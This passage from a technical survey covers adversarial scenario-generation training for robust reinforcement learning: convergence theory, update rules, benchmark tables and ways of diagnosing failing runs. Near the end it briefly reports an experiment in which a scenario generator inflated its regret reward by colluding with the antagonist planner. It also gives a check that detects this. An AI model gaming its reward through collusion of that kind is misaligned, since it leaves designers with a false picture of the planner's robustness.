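Zhang and colleagues first start from K = −4.6 and L = 0. The factor is 0.63, so the planner keeps the system stable when nothing disturbs it. They then freeze the planner and train the adversary with exact gradients and tiny steps. L rises to about 2.5, where the factor reaches 1 and the system becomes unstable. The adversary has no best response to this planner, because a disturbance can add more to the adversary's objective than its penalty subtracts, so a larger disturbance always scores higher.

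A planner is called robustly stabilising if the adversary eventually stops gaining by pushing harder. H-infinity control imposes this condition. In the example, any K between about −8.2 and −3.8 stabilises the undisturbed system, but only values between about −6.7 and −4.9 are robustly stabilising. A planner that works well without an adversary may therefore be an unsafe starting point for training against one.

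Training can also diverge from a good starting point. Zhang and colleagues started from K = −6.6, which is robustly stabilising, and gave each player 100 updates per phase. The adversary settled at its best response, L = −2.56. When the planner then trained against this frozen adversary, it moved steadily towards instability, and would have done so even with infinitesimal steps. This happens because the adversary's penalty, 13.6s² per step at L = −2.56, is subtracted from the planner's cost. Once the planner has weakened its control to about K = −3.5, the amount subtracted exceeds the planner's own costs, so it can lower its total cost by letting the state grow. The system becomes unstable at about K = −2.9.

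Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for a more cautious schedule. The planner takes one small step, the adversary trains to its best response, and the cycle repeats. If the first planner is robustly stabilising and its steps are small enough, every later planner is also robustly stabilising, and K converges to its equilibrium value at a rate of 1/N after N planner updates. In simulations that started from a robustly stabilising planner, single alternating updates and simultaneous updates also worked in most cases. Some schedules with several adversary updates per phase still failed, and they could not determine exactly which starting points are safe for these variants.

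They also fixed the first example by adjusting K from −4.6 until it was robustly stabilising before adversarial training. The players then converged with one update each, which suggests that the starting point had caused the failure.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* why gradient descent doesn't by itself keep the planner inside the safe region. In the ordinary problem, without an adversary, the cost goes to infinity as the planner approaches instability, which acts as a barrier. In the robust version, the cost can stay finite right up to the boundary of the safe region, so it no longer acts as a barrier. They prove that a suitable method still stays inside the region and converges when it has to estimate gradients from simulator runs. The proof covers only linear systems over a fixed number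 of steps. A neural planner that starts from random weights has no comparable guarantee.

### RARL in control experiments

*Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) tested RARL on five simulated control problems. Two were randomly generated systems that differed in whether the disturbance limit depended on the planner's action. The others were a pole balanced on a cart, a two-thruster drone and a small electricity grid. The table gives each method's loss, where lower is better. For the last three columns, Donti and colleagues searched separately for the most damaging disturbance against each method.

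| System | RARL, ordinary conditions | RARL, worst disturbance | PPO without an adversary, worst disturbance | Robust linear controller, worst disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random system, limit independent of the action | 27 | unstable | unstable | 1,009 |
| Random system, limit depends on the action | 147 | unstable | unstable | 1,900 |
| Pole on a cart | 8.3 | 41.2 | 172.1 | 42.2 |
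| Drone | 12.2 | 63.1 | 137.6 | 64.8 |
| Electricity grid | 0.67 | 2.17 | unstable | 0.99 |

RARL did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the last three systems, and about as well as the robust linear controller on two of them. On the random systems, RARL's planners worked under ordinary conditions but lost control under the worst disturbance. They also frequently became unstable in tests during training, so the result could depend on when a designer stopped the run. The linear controller never lost control, because its design guarantees stability for every disturbance within the limit.

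These results seem to contradict Pinto and colleagues, who reported that RARL made training *more* stable on their five simulated robots. The adversary's strength may explain the difference. Pinto and colleagues capped its force at a fixed level. In Donti and colleagues' systems, the permitted disturbance grows with the state, so a system that starts to diverge can receive larger and larger pushes. The linear example penalizes the disturbance but does not cap it.

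One player may also learn much faster than the other. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to upset it is easier than learning to control it. The adversary then improves faster, and the planner trains mostly on episodes in which it has already lost control. Zhai and colleagues warn that this can leave the planner less robust than before. A generator that fixes a bounded scenario in advance can't keep pushing harder in response to the planner, so cycling is probably the more common failure with such a generator.

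## Update rules that converge, and what they assume

Plain gradient steps spiral outwards in the game f(x, y) = xy because each player reacts to its opponent's current position just as the opponent leaves it. Extragradient, a method that Korpelevich developed in 1976, corrects for this with a trial step. Both players step as usual, measure their gradients at the trial point, return to where they started and apply those gradients instead:

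$$\tilde x=x+\eta y,\quad \tilde y=y-\eta x,\qquad x'=x+\eta\tilde y,\quad y'=y-\eta\tilde x.$$

Substituting the first pair into the second gives x′ = (1 − η²)x + ηy and y′ = (1 − η²)y − ηx. The trial step has added a small pull towards the solution, and each update multiplies the squared distance from it by

$$(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2=1-\eta^2+\eta^4.$$

This factor is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, 100 updates shrink the distance to 61% of its starting value, whereas 100 plain simultaneous steps would multiply it by 1.6.

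Extragradient needs two gradients per update. In scenario training the second one may require a new batch of episodes, because the trial planner and generator differ from the pair that produced the first batch. Optimistic gradient steps avoid this by reusing the previous gradient to guess the next:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+2\eta y_t-\eta y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-2\eta x_t+\eta x_{t-1}.$$

At η = 0.1 they shrink the distance by about as much as extragradient does, at half the cost.

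*On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) cites a proof that extragradient's last iterate converges at a rate of 1/K after K updates on monotone problems, which include games where J is concave in the planner's parameters and convex in the generator's. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) extends guarantees for optimistic-style methods to some games without this concave-convex shape, but those guarantees still assume other structure. One version requires the players' joint step always to point at least partly towards the solution, which nobody can check for two neural networks and a simulator.

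Extragradient can also converge to the wrong point. In the game f = −3x² + 4xy − y², with η = 0.1, it converges to the same false limit as plain steps, (0, 0), slightly more slowly.

### Two time scales

Different learning rates can deal with this false limit. The two-time-scale update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta J,\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi-\eta\,\nabla_\psi J,$$

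with a ratio ρ above 1, so that the generator learns faster. This is the right way round for a planner that engineers will freeze and deploy. If the generator stays close to its best response, the planner's gradient approximates the slope of its worst-case return, Φ(θ) = min over ψ of J(θ, ψ). A faster planner would push training towards the game in which the generator commits first.

In the example, with small steps, (0, 0) stops attracting the pair once ρ exceeds 3. The pair then has no point to converge to, because the game has no saddle point, but the designer can at least see that training has failed.

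A fast generator is not enough in the game xy, because its objective has no curvature. Its best response to any positive x is to lower y forever. Convergence proofs therefore assume either curvature or a weaker substitute, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality:

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla_\psi J(\theta,\psi)\rVert^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(J(\theta,\psi)-\Phi(\theta)\big).$$

The inequality means that the generator's slope can be small only when the generator is close to its best response. The driving game violates it because, against a planner at 10 m/s, the return is flat around a 50 m cut-in, even though an 8 m cut-in would be far worse for the planner.

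Where the inequality does hold, the necessary ratio depends on the condition number κ = ℓ/μ, where ℓ limits how fast the gradients can change. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proves that a fixed ratio must be of order κ². With a ratio of smaller order, training can fail to find a stationary point of Φ even with exact gradients. A larger one only slows the planner down. At the best ratio, the number of updates needed to bring the slope of Φ below ε grows as

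$$\frac{\kappa^2\ell}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\kappa^4\ell\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates. No choice of non-increasing step sizes improves on this in the worst case. A method called Smoothed-AGDA, which keeps the planner near a slow-moving average of its past weights, replaces κ² with κ and κ⁴ with κ², up to logarithmic factors. With κ = 10, the factor in the noise term falls from 10,000 to 100, which could matter a lot in reinforcement learning, where gradients are noisy. But nobody knows κ for a neural generator, so in practice the designer has to find the ratio by trial.

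### Accounting for the other player's reaction

Instead of waiting for the generator to catch up, the planner can include the generator's reaction in its own gradient. Let ψ*(θ) be the generator's best response. Differentiating the generator's condition for a minimum gives the leader's gradient:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta J-\nabla^2_{\theta\psi}J\,\big(\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}J\big)^{-1}\nabla_\psi J.$$

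The first term is the ordinary gradient, and the second corrects for how the generator will move when θ changes. In a zero-sum game, the correction vanishes once the generator reaches its best response, because ∇_ψJ is then zero. The correction therefore matters before the generator reaches that point, or when the two objectives are not exact opposites.

One approximation that takes little compute is to look only one gradient step ahead. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies this to the game xy. A planner that accounts for the generator's move to y − ηx should increase x(y − ηx). The planner's gradient is then y − 2ηx, and the −2ηx term pulls x towards zero. If both players use step size η, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a fraction of about η²/2 per update on average, much as with extragradient.

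The full correction takes a lot of computation because each gradient requires solving the follower's problem and then inverting a matrix of second derivatives, as *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) explains. For a generator with a million weights, that matrix has a trillion entries. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the correction and relies on a faster follower instead. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which designs a robot's body together with its controller, keeps the correction but estimates it from sampled episodes.

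### MAGICS: the critic as leader

The critic is a third learner, and its objective is not the opposite of either player's. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the leader-follower scheme to include it, so that the critic leads, the planner follows, and an adversary that disturbs the robot at every step moves last. M2TD3 has the opposite arrangement, with the critic on the lowest of its three levels.

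Each update has two parts. The planner and the adversary take gradient steps on two time scales, with the adversary faster. The critic, with parameters φ and prediction error L, then follows

$$\frac{dL}{d\varphi}=\nabla_\varphi L-h_1^{\top}H^{-1}h_2.$$

Here h₁ measures how the two players' gradients change with the critic, h₂ measures how the critic's error changes with the players' weights, and H contains the second derivatives of J with respect to both sets of weights. An ordinary critic treats the players as fixed while it learns. The correction accounts for how a change in the critic changes both players, which changes what the critic has to predict.

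Wang and colleagues prove that all three networks converge if training starts close enough to a strict local equilibrium, where the second-order conditions hold as well as the first. The adversary's learning-rate ratio must also exceed a finite threshold, the critic's learning rate must become negligible relative to the players', and the gradients must be smooth with zero-mean noise. A second result generalises the false-limit example by showing that a high enough ratio makes a non-degenerate stationary point unstable if it isn't an equilibrium, so a small disturbance can dislodge the pair from it. A designer can't use the theorem to compute the threshold or the size of the starting neighbourhood for a neural network, and a run from random weights may well start outside that neighbourhood.

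The correction makes a gradient step take about 5.5 times as much computation with A2C, an actor-critic method that learns only from fresh episodes. With SAC, which reuses stored data, the factor is 10.5. Approximating H lowers it to 1.8, but the theorem assumes the exact gradient.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues compared the full method with two others. One kept the two time scales but removed the critic's correction, and the other also gave all the networks the same learning rate. Each planner then faced the adversaries from all three methods. Averaged over those adversaries, the results were:

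| Task and base algorithm | MAGICS | Two time scales only | Equal learning rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, A2C (win rate) | 73.6% | 38.4% | 56.9% |
| Pendulum, SAC (win rate) | 70.2% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| Half-cheetah, A2C (return) | 1,021 | 309 | 368 |
| Half-cheetah, SAC (return) | 1,487 | 1,218 | 1,009 |

Two time scales without the correction did worse than equal rates in three of the four rows, so the gain seems to come from the critic's correction rather than from separating the learning rates. On the pendulum with SAC, that gain was small. Wang and colleagues also describe the MAGICS adversary as the stronger opponent. With SAC on the pendulum it was much stronger than the equal-rate adversary, but with A2C the equal-rate planner won more often against the MAGICS adversary (59.6%) than against the adversary it had trained with (53.0%).

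MAGICS also trained a controller for a real four-legged robot, using simulated tugs of up to 50 newtons. A person then pulled the robot from various angles. The robot stayed upright for the full 25 seconds with the MAGICS controller, through a peak force above 120 newtons, but fell at a lower force with the controller from an earlier adversarial method. Because a person cannot repeat the same pulls exactly, this is only a rough comparison.

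### NCC: a generator made of probabilities

The MAGICS theorem is local because both players are neural networks. Monette and colleagues get a guarantee from any starting point by giving up the generator network. Their method, NCC (for "nonconvex-concave"), starts with a fixed list of N scenarios. The generator is just a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_N, one for each scenario. With s_i(θ) for the planner's regret in scenario i, the problem is

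$$\min_\theta\;\max_{p}\;\sum_i p_i\,s_i(\theta)+\alpha H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

H is the entropy of the distribution, and α sets the size of the bonus for spreading probability over many scenarios. Without the bonus, the objective is a straight line in each p_i. The generator's best response is then to put everything on the scenario with the highest regret, and it jumps whenever another scenario overtakes. The bonus adds a second derivative of −α/p_i, which is never weaker than −α. This makes the generator's problem strongly concave, so it has exactly one best response, and that response shifts smoothly as the planner learns:

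$$p_i\propto\exp(s_i/\alpha).$$

ADD's target distribution has the same form, with κ = 1/α. In the driving game, a planner at 10 m/s has regrets of 1.25, 0 and 0.5 at 8, 20 and 50 m. With α = 0.5, the values of exp(regret/α) are 12.18, 1 and 2.72, so the target probabilities are about 0.77, 0.06 and 0.17. With α = 0.1, the 8 m cut-in has a probability of more than 99.9%, so the generator again picks the same scenario almost every time.

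With the bonus, the planner trains against a softened worst case. Its average regret under the generator's best distribution can be as much as α log N below its regret in the worst scenario. For their mazes, Monette and colleagues list 4,000 scenarios and bonus strengths of 0.032 and 0.05, which allow gaps of up to 0.27 and 0.41 respectively. These gaps are large if returns run from 0 to 1.

Each iteration of the theoretical algorithm has four steps:

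1. Draw a batch of training scenarios according to p.
2. Run the planner in every scenario on the list to estimate the regrets.
3. Take one policy-gradient step on the planner, using the batch.
4. Move p by η_p(s + α∇H(p)), then project it back so that the probabilities sum to 1 and none falls below a small floor ξ.

The theorem uses a generator learning rate of order 1/ℓ and a planner learning rate of order α²/ℓ³. The ratio is then (ℓ/α)², the same order κ² that Ha found for PŁ games. With Δ for the initial distance from the best worst-case objective, the algorithm finds a planner for which the slope of that objective is below ε in a number of iterations of order

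$$\frac{\Delta\,\ell^3}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\ell^3}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^4}.$$

The proof requires a finite list of scenarios, episodes of limited length and a smooth policy that gives every action some minimum probability. The score must be regret or negative return, so that the game stays zero-sum. Under these conditions, the best planner found during the run, which may not be the last, is guaranteed to be a stationary point. A stationary point can still be a poor planner, and the guarantee does not cover scenarios outside the list.

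The constants are also far from practical. The curvature of the bonus can reach α/ξ, so κ is at least 1/ξ. The floor ξ can't exceed 1/N, so with 4,000 scenarios κ is at least 4,000 and κ² is at least 16 million. Monette and colleagues' learning rates differed by a factor of 100 or less, but they used an adaptive optimiser, so that factor isn't directly comparable with κ².

### What NCC does in practice

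The practical version differs from the theory, partly because the theoretical choices performed worse. It trains the planner with PPO and allows non-smooth networks. In two of the three test environments, it also keeps adding new random scenarios to the list and dropping low-scoring ones.

It can also replace regret with learnability, which is not the opposite of the planner's return. Rutherford and colleagues' definition of learnability requires a clear success or failure, so Monette and colleagues generalised it. Their score multiplies the spread of returns within a scenario by a bell curve centred on the planner's average return across the list, so scenarios with unusually high or low returns count for less.

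They compared NCC with random scenarios, PLR and Sampling for Learnability, with ten training runs per method:

- In mazes with 60 walls, where they could compute exact regret, NCC raised the solve rate on held-out mazes. NCC with regret also did much better than every other method on the hardest solvable mazes.
- In XLand-Minigrid, a family of grid worlds with varied rules and goals, NCC had its largest lead in solve rate, but only with learnability as the score.
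- In Craftax, a survival game, NCC with generalised learnability beat the best earlier method, a version of PLR. Sampling for Learnability did about as well once it used the same new score.

The maze result is the best evidence for the theory, since it used a zero-sum score. The XLand result is hard to credit to the theorem because learnability breaks the zero-sum condition, and the published XLand settings set α to zero, which removes the strong concavity the proof depends on. In Craftax, the new score may explain most of the gain.

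Running time depended on the environment. In XLand, NCC with learnability took 3.5 hours per run, compared with 9.3 for Sampling for Learnability and 2.8 for PLR. In Craftax, it was the slowest at 5.6 hours, compared with 4.5 for Sampling for Learnability and 3.4 for PLR.

### Training over distributions of players

NCC lets only the generator randomise. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, let both players do so. They look for a distribution P over planner weights and a distribution Q over adversary weights:

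$$\max_P\;\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P,\;\psi\sim Q}\,[J(\theta,\psi)].$$

This objective is linear in each distribution, however irregular J is in the weights. Nobody can store a full distribution over the weights of a network, so the method draws samples by adding noise to gradient steps, a technique known as Langevin dynamics:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi,\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi-\eta\,\nabla_\psi J+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi'.$$

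Here ξ and ξ′ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and ε sets the amount of noise. The algorithm takes several such steps per round and averages the weights they produce.

The argument for noise comes from games such as J = (θψ)² − θψ, with θ and ψ both between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is at zero, where the return is 0, but the gradient also vanishes wherever θψ = 0.5, where the return is −0.25. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient and extragradient training, in the limit of tiny steps, get stuck on this curve if they start with θψ above 0.5. Two time scales wouldn't help, because every planner with θ above 0.25 has a worst-case return of exactly −0.25. The slope of its worst-case return is therefore zero and the stationarity guarantee is met, although θ = 0 would secure a return of 0. With noise, the expected value of θψ moves off the curve towards zero within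 two steps. This proof of escape covers one small game and doesn't establish convergence for neural networks.

Kamalaruban and colleagues compared training methods on eight simulated robot tasks in which the adversary controlled a tenth of every action. They trained each method five times, then tested the planners after changing the robots' mass and friction. Planners trained with Langevin dynamics generally performed better than those trained with gradient or extragradient steps, including on an inverted pendulum where earlier adversarial training had failed.

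The comparison gave Langevin training some advantages. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried 24 combinations of noise settings for it but only six for each alternative, and let it take up to 15 gradient steps per round. They also found that noisy training without an adversary matched or beat noiseless training with one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the noise rather than from approaching an equilibrium. The noise fades almost completely by the end of training, and the output is a single planner rather than the distribution the theory describes.

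### An adversary limited to a few gradient steps

Fiez and colleagues change the opponent instead. They assume an adversary that starts afresh each time from a random point z and takes T gradient steps, rather than one that finds its exact best response. Write A(θ, z) for where it ends up. The planner then has an ordinary one-player problem, to raise

$$g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\,[J(\theta,A(\theta,z))],$$

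and its gradient passes back through all T steps of the adversary:

$$\nabla g=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\nabla_\theta J+\left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\psi J\right].$$

In the game xy, for example, T steps take the adversary from a start y₀ to y₀ − ηTx. If the starts average zero, the planner's objective is −ηTx², which has its maximum at the solution, x = 0. A planner that ignores the second term of the gradient still moves toward this maximum, at half the speed. The fresh starts therefore stop the cycling, and differentiating through the adversary speeds up convergence. Fiez and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-parameter GAN that cycles under standard training.

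With smooth objectives, the method finds an approximate stationary point in on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient computations, and it makes nearly steady progress, so it can't cycle. But the constants can grow exponentially with T, the number of adversary steps. The bound on how sharply the adversary's answer changes with the planner is (1 + ηL)^T, where L bounds how fast the gradients change. With ηL = 0.5, the bound is about 58 for ten steps and 3,300 for twenty. The measured gradients did not grow this way in a handwritten-digit classifier. Differentiating through ten adversary steps also made the classifier more robust than standard adversarial training did, although neither method limited how far the adversary could change the image.

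The theory excludes projection, the usual way of returning a scenario to its permitted range after each step, because projection isn't smooth. A scenario generator would therefore need another way to stay within physical limits. The method also needs derivatives of J with respect to the scenario, which usually means relying on a critic to estimate them.

The larger concern is that the planner trains only against what this adversary can find. In the driving game with the smooth critic, a generator that always restarts at 50 m and takes ten steps stays at 50 m, so the planner never trains on a dangerous cut-in. Fiez and colleagues allow several algorithms or starting points and train the planner against the worst result. This would help if the starting points cover the range of distances.

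### How far the newest results relax the assumptions

These guarantees either restrict the generator or assume that it solves its own problem almost exactly. NCC's generator can't invent scenarios, and the limited adversary can't search for long. The PŁ condition rules out flat regions and poor local minima, where a generator is most likely to need help. ADV-0's theorem also assumes exact best responses. In 2026, Mead and colleagues still state the standard guarantee of regret-based training as conditional on the players reaching a Nash equilibrium.

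Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, come closest to removing the restriction on the generator. They prove that when both players are two-layer neural networks, alternating gradient steps from suitable random initial weights reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability. The number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. But the game must be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, with a simple bilinear link between them. The networks must also be very wide, with on the order of n³/d hidden units for n training examples of d numbers each. For 1,000 examples of 100 numbers, n³/d is 10 million. A driving return that jumps at the stopping distance doesn't have the required convex-concave form, however wide the networks are.

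Work from 2026 mostly proves stronger forms of convergence, but for simple players. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proves that the final policies converge, not just the best ones found during training, when the leader updates slowly and the follower updates quickly. The proof is for policies stored as tables, and its equilibrium includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a KL penalty, which is closely related to NCC's entropy bonus, to give a game between a simulator model and a critic a unique saddle point. The convergence guarantee applies to the average of the strategies over time, so a designer who keeps only the last network doesn't get it. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) also regularises the follower, but it solves the follower's problem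 again at every step. This is feasible for a finite list of actions, but much less so for a generator that must run a simulator to evaluate each proposal.

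## Recognising and repairing a failing training run

No existing guarantee covers two large networks with a simulator between them, so practitioners have to judge from the logs whether training is working. The planner's training return is a poor guide on its own because it falls both when the planner gets worse and when the generator finds harder scenarios. Two fixed test sets, one of ordinary scenarios and one of hard ones, help distinguish these cases. If the training return drops while the returns on both sets keep rising, the run is probably healthy.

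### The generator repeats a few scenarios

The first sign of early narrowing is usually a drop in the generator's entropy. The exponential of the entropy is easier to read because it gives an effective number of scenarios. If a generator in the driving game proposes one cut-in 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, its entropy is 0.17 and its effective number of scenarios is about 1.2.

A narrow generator isn't always a fault, since a good planner may have only a few weaknesses left. A quick test is to score a few hundred random scenarios with the generator's reward. If many of them score higher than the generator's proposals, it has narrowed too early.

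*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied this failure in PAIRED, which estimates regret with a second planner, the antagonist. The generator builds mazes of 13 × 13 cells by placing up to 60 walls one at a time, then the goal and the starting position. It has more than 169 parameters to set but receives only one reward, after both planners have run. The planners also keep changing, so the same maze can earn a different reward later. The generator's entropy collapsed before training ended, and its mazes became sparse.

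The simplest repair is to add an entropy bonus c·H, like NCC's, to a network's objective. The existing PAIRED code had c = 0. Mediratta and colleagues used 0.05 for the generator and 0.005 for the two planners, and the share of test mazes solved rose from 21% to 52%. In a version with a fixed budget of 25 walls and a generator coefficient of 0.01, the share rose from 24% to 45%. All three networks received a bonus, so the results don't show how much the generator's own bonus contributed. The generator coefficients differed tenfold across environments, so the bonus will probably need tuning.

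If the generator's reward is learnability, the planner's entropy matters too. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a language-model system in which one role writes problems and another solves them. With one training objective, the solver's entropy collapsed rapidly and its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1. The writer gets no reward for problems with those solve rates, so it had almost no signal to learn from. An entropy bonus for the generator would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the solver.

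### One planner falls behind and the scenarios get easier

Mediratta and colleagues found a different failure in a car-racing game, where the generator draws a closed track by choosing 12 control points. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler. The protagonist is the planner that PAIRED is meant to improve, but its return stalled while the antagonist kept doing well on these tracks. The estimated regret was therefore large even on easy tracks, so the generator had no incentive to propose anything else. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks, while the antagonist drove them easily despite having trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

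*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) had already reported PAIRED's tracks losing complexity in this way. You can confirm this failure by running both planners on a few simple scenarios that never change. If a performance gap persists, one planner is stuck, and the generator isn't just keeping scenarios simple until both improve.

Since the antagonist can already do the task, the protagonist can learn by copying it. Mediratta and colleagues add a penalty to the protagonist's usual PPO loss:

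$$L_{\text{PPO}} + c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_P)\big].$$

π_A is the antagonist's policy and π_P is the protagonist's, and the penalty is large when the two policies give different actions in the same situation. In two-way imitation, the antagonist also copies the protagonist. The car racing experiments set c to 0.5 and applied the penalty at every tenth update.

They also tried a different optimiser, replacing the trained generator with the random edits of ACCEL but keeping PAIRED's regret estimate as the score. The table gives average returns on 20 replicas of Formula 1 circuits, over ten training runs, and the share of 12 test mazes solved, over five runs:

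| Change to PAIRED | Car racing, return | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0 to 60 walls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| One-way imitation | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way imitation | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| Entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Random edits instead of a trained generator | – | – | 50% |
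| Replay method, for comparison | 531 (PLR) | 64% (PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus is the only single change that helped in every column, so it is the one to try first. Imitation is harder to recommend. Two-way imitation combined with the bonus gave the best result in car racing, but on its own it halved the solve rate in the mazes with up to 60 walls. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that it didn't help in the 25-wall mazes because the two planners were already about equally good. Imitation may also weaken the generator's signal, since copying shrinks the gap between the planners.

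Random edits also did better than PAIRED's trained generator on a two-legged walker, though worse than ACCEL with its usual score. In mazes, combining random edits with one-way imitation solved 79%, against 75% for ACCEL, over ten runs. But ACCEL had solved only 61% in the earlier comparison, so a four-point difference is little evidence of an improvement. Mediratta and colleagues also tuned the repaired versions on three of the test circuits and three of the test mazes, which favours those versions, though tuning is unlikely to explain a jump from 26 to 498.

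Later evidence on imitation is mostly discouraging. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots on terrain with eight adjustable parameters, using five runs per method. One-way imitation changed PAIRED's success rate on random terrain by at most 1.3 percentage points on any robot. Two-way imitation cut success from 11.3% to 0.2% on the Go2 robot, but on Spot it raised success on unfamiliar terrain from 14.9% to 23.2%, the best of 14 methods.

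Random edits did better, improving PAIRED's results on unfamiliar terrain for all five robots, most of all on Go2, where success rose from 10.0% to 29.6%. None of the 14 methods isolates the entropy bonus, so its large effect in mazes and car racing has not been comparably tested on these robots.

A large regret estimate can also come from collusion between the generator and the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dennis and colleagues in which the generator could change the resistance of a robot's joint during an episode, so it could raise the estimated regret by helping the antagonist instead of finding a weakness in the protagonist. One check is to record the forces from the antagonist's episode and apply the same sequence to the protagonist. If the gap mostly disappears, the generator was treating the two planners differently. Fixing the scenario before either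 planner starts prevents this form of help.

### The planner's return stays at the floor

A return that never leaves its minimum can mean that the planner isn't learning, that the scenarios are unsolvable or that they are too hard for a beginner. Two tests separate these causes:

1. Train the planner on easy scenarios for a while. If it still fails, look for a fault in its reward, observations or learning algorithm.
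2. If it succeeds, run an expert or another trained planner in the generator's scenarios. If the expert fails too, the scenarios may be unsolvable, and a filter like AlignADV's is worth trying. If the expert succeeds, start with easier scenarios.

The results of Gilewicz and colleagues suggest how much an easy start can matter, although no adversary is involved in these four methods. The planners had to walk a set distance without falling. The table gives success rates on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method had trained on:

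| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, full difficulty range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| The same, scaled to a tenth | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| The same, scaled by a random amount | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Difficulty rises with success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

Training on easy terrain alone accounts for most of the gain on random terrain, but the results on structured terrain show why difficulty should still rise. The method in the last row gives each terrain 11 levels of difficulty. A terrain moves up a level when at least half of the 32 robots on it succeed, and down when they cover less than half of the distance they were told to walk. This method was among the best in 13 of the benchmark's 20 comparisons, more than any other, while training at full difficulty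 was among the best in none. The choice of method made little difference on Spot, where all 14 methods came within 3.8 points of each other on random terrain.

In an adversarial game, the designer can limit the generator's strength instead of the terrain. RARL caps the adversary's force. In 2024, Reddi and colleagues proposed limiting the adversary's rationality, so that it starts with nearly random choices and gradually moves towards its best response. ADV-0's temperature β has a similar effect, and lowering it during training would give the same kind of schedule.

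A schedule that depends only on time can still end in failure, as it did with Dennis and colleagues' hopper. A schedule that raised the limit only after the planner succeeded at the current level, and lowered it after repeated failure, would have stopped the increase earlier.

### Returns swing without progress

Regular swings in the return suggest that the generator and planner are cycling, but an unstable learning algorithm can produce similar curves. One way to tell the two apart is to freeze the generator and keep training the planner. If the return still swings, the planner's learning rate or critic is the more likely cause.

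If the return settles, testing the current planner against saved copies of the generator can show whether the planner is improving or cycling. An improving planner should do at least as well as its predecessors against most of the copies, while a cycling planner gains against one copy and loses against another. In the driving game, slowing from 20 to 10 m/s removes all regret at the 20 m cut-in but adds 0.5 at the 50 m one.

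The easiest repair is to shorten the training phases. Another option is to use an update rule such as extragradient, and a third is to train the planner against several generators. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues proposed training against a population of adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode. The planner then can't improve its average return by exploiting the behaviour of a single opponent.

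Suppose three generators in the driving game propose the 8, 20 and 50 m cut-ins. The planner's average regret is then 0.33 at 5 m/s, 0.58 at 10 m/s and 0.92 at 20 m/s, so it chooses 5 m/s. But if all three generators switch to their best response, they all propose 50 m and the cycle starts again. A population therefore helps only while its members differ. Logging the distance between their proposals would show when they have converged, and keeping some old generators frozen in the population would prevent all of them from converging.

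### Skills learned earlier disappear

The clearest sign of forgetting is that the planner's return falls on stored scenarios it used to handle but holds steady against the current generator. If an old copy of the planner still succeeds in the stored scenarios, they haven't changed, which confirms that the current planner has lost the skill.

PLR and ACCEL counter this by replaying stored scenarios, which they draw by rank and age:

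$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{rank}_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}_j^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{\text{age}_i}{\sum_j \text{age}_j}.$$

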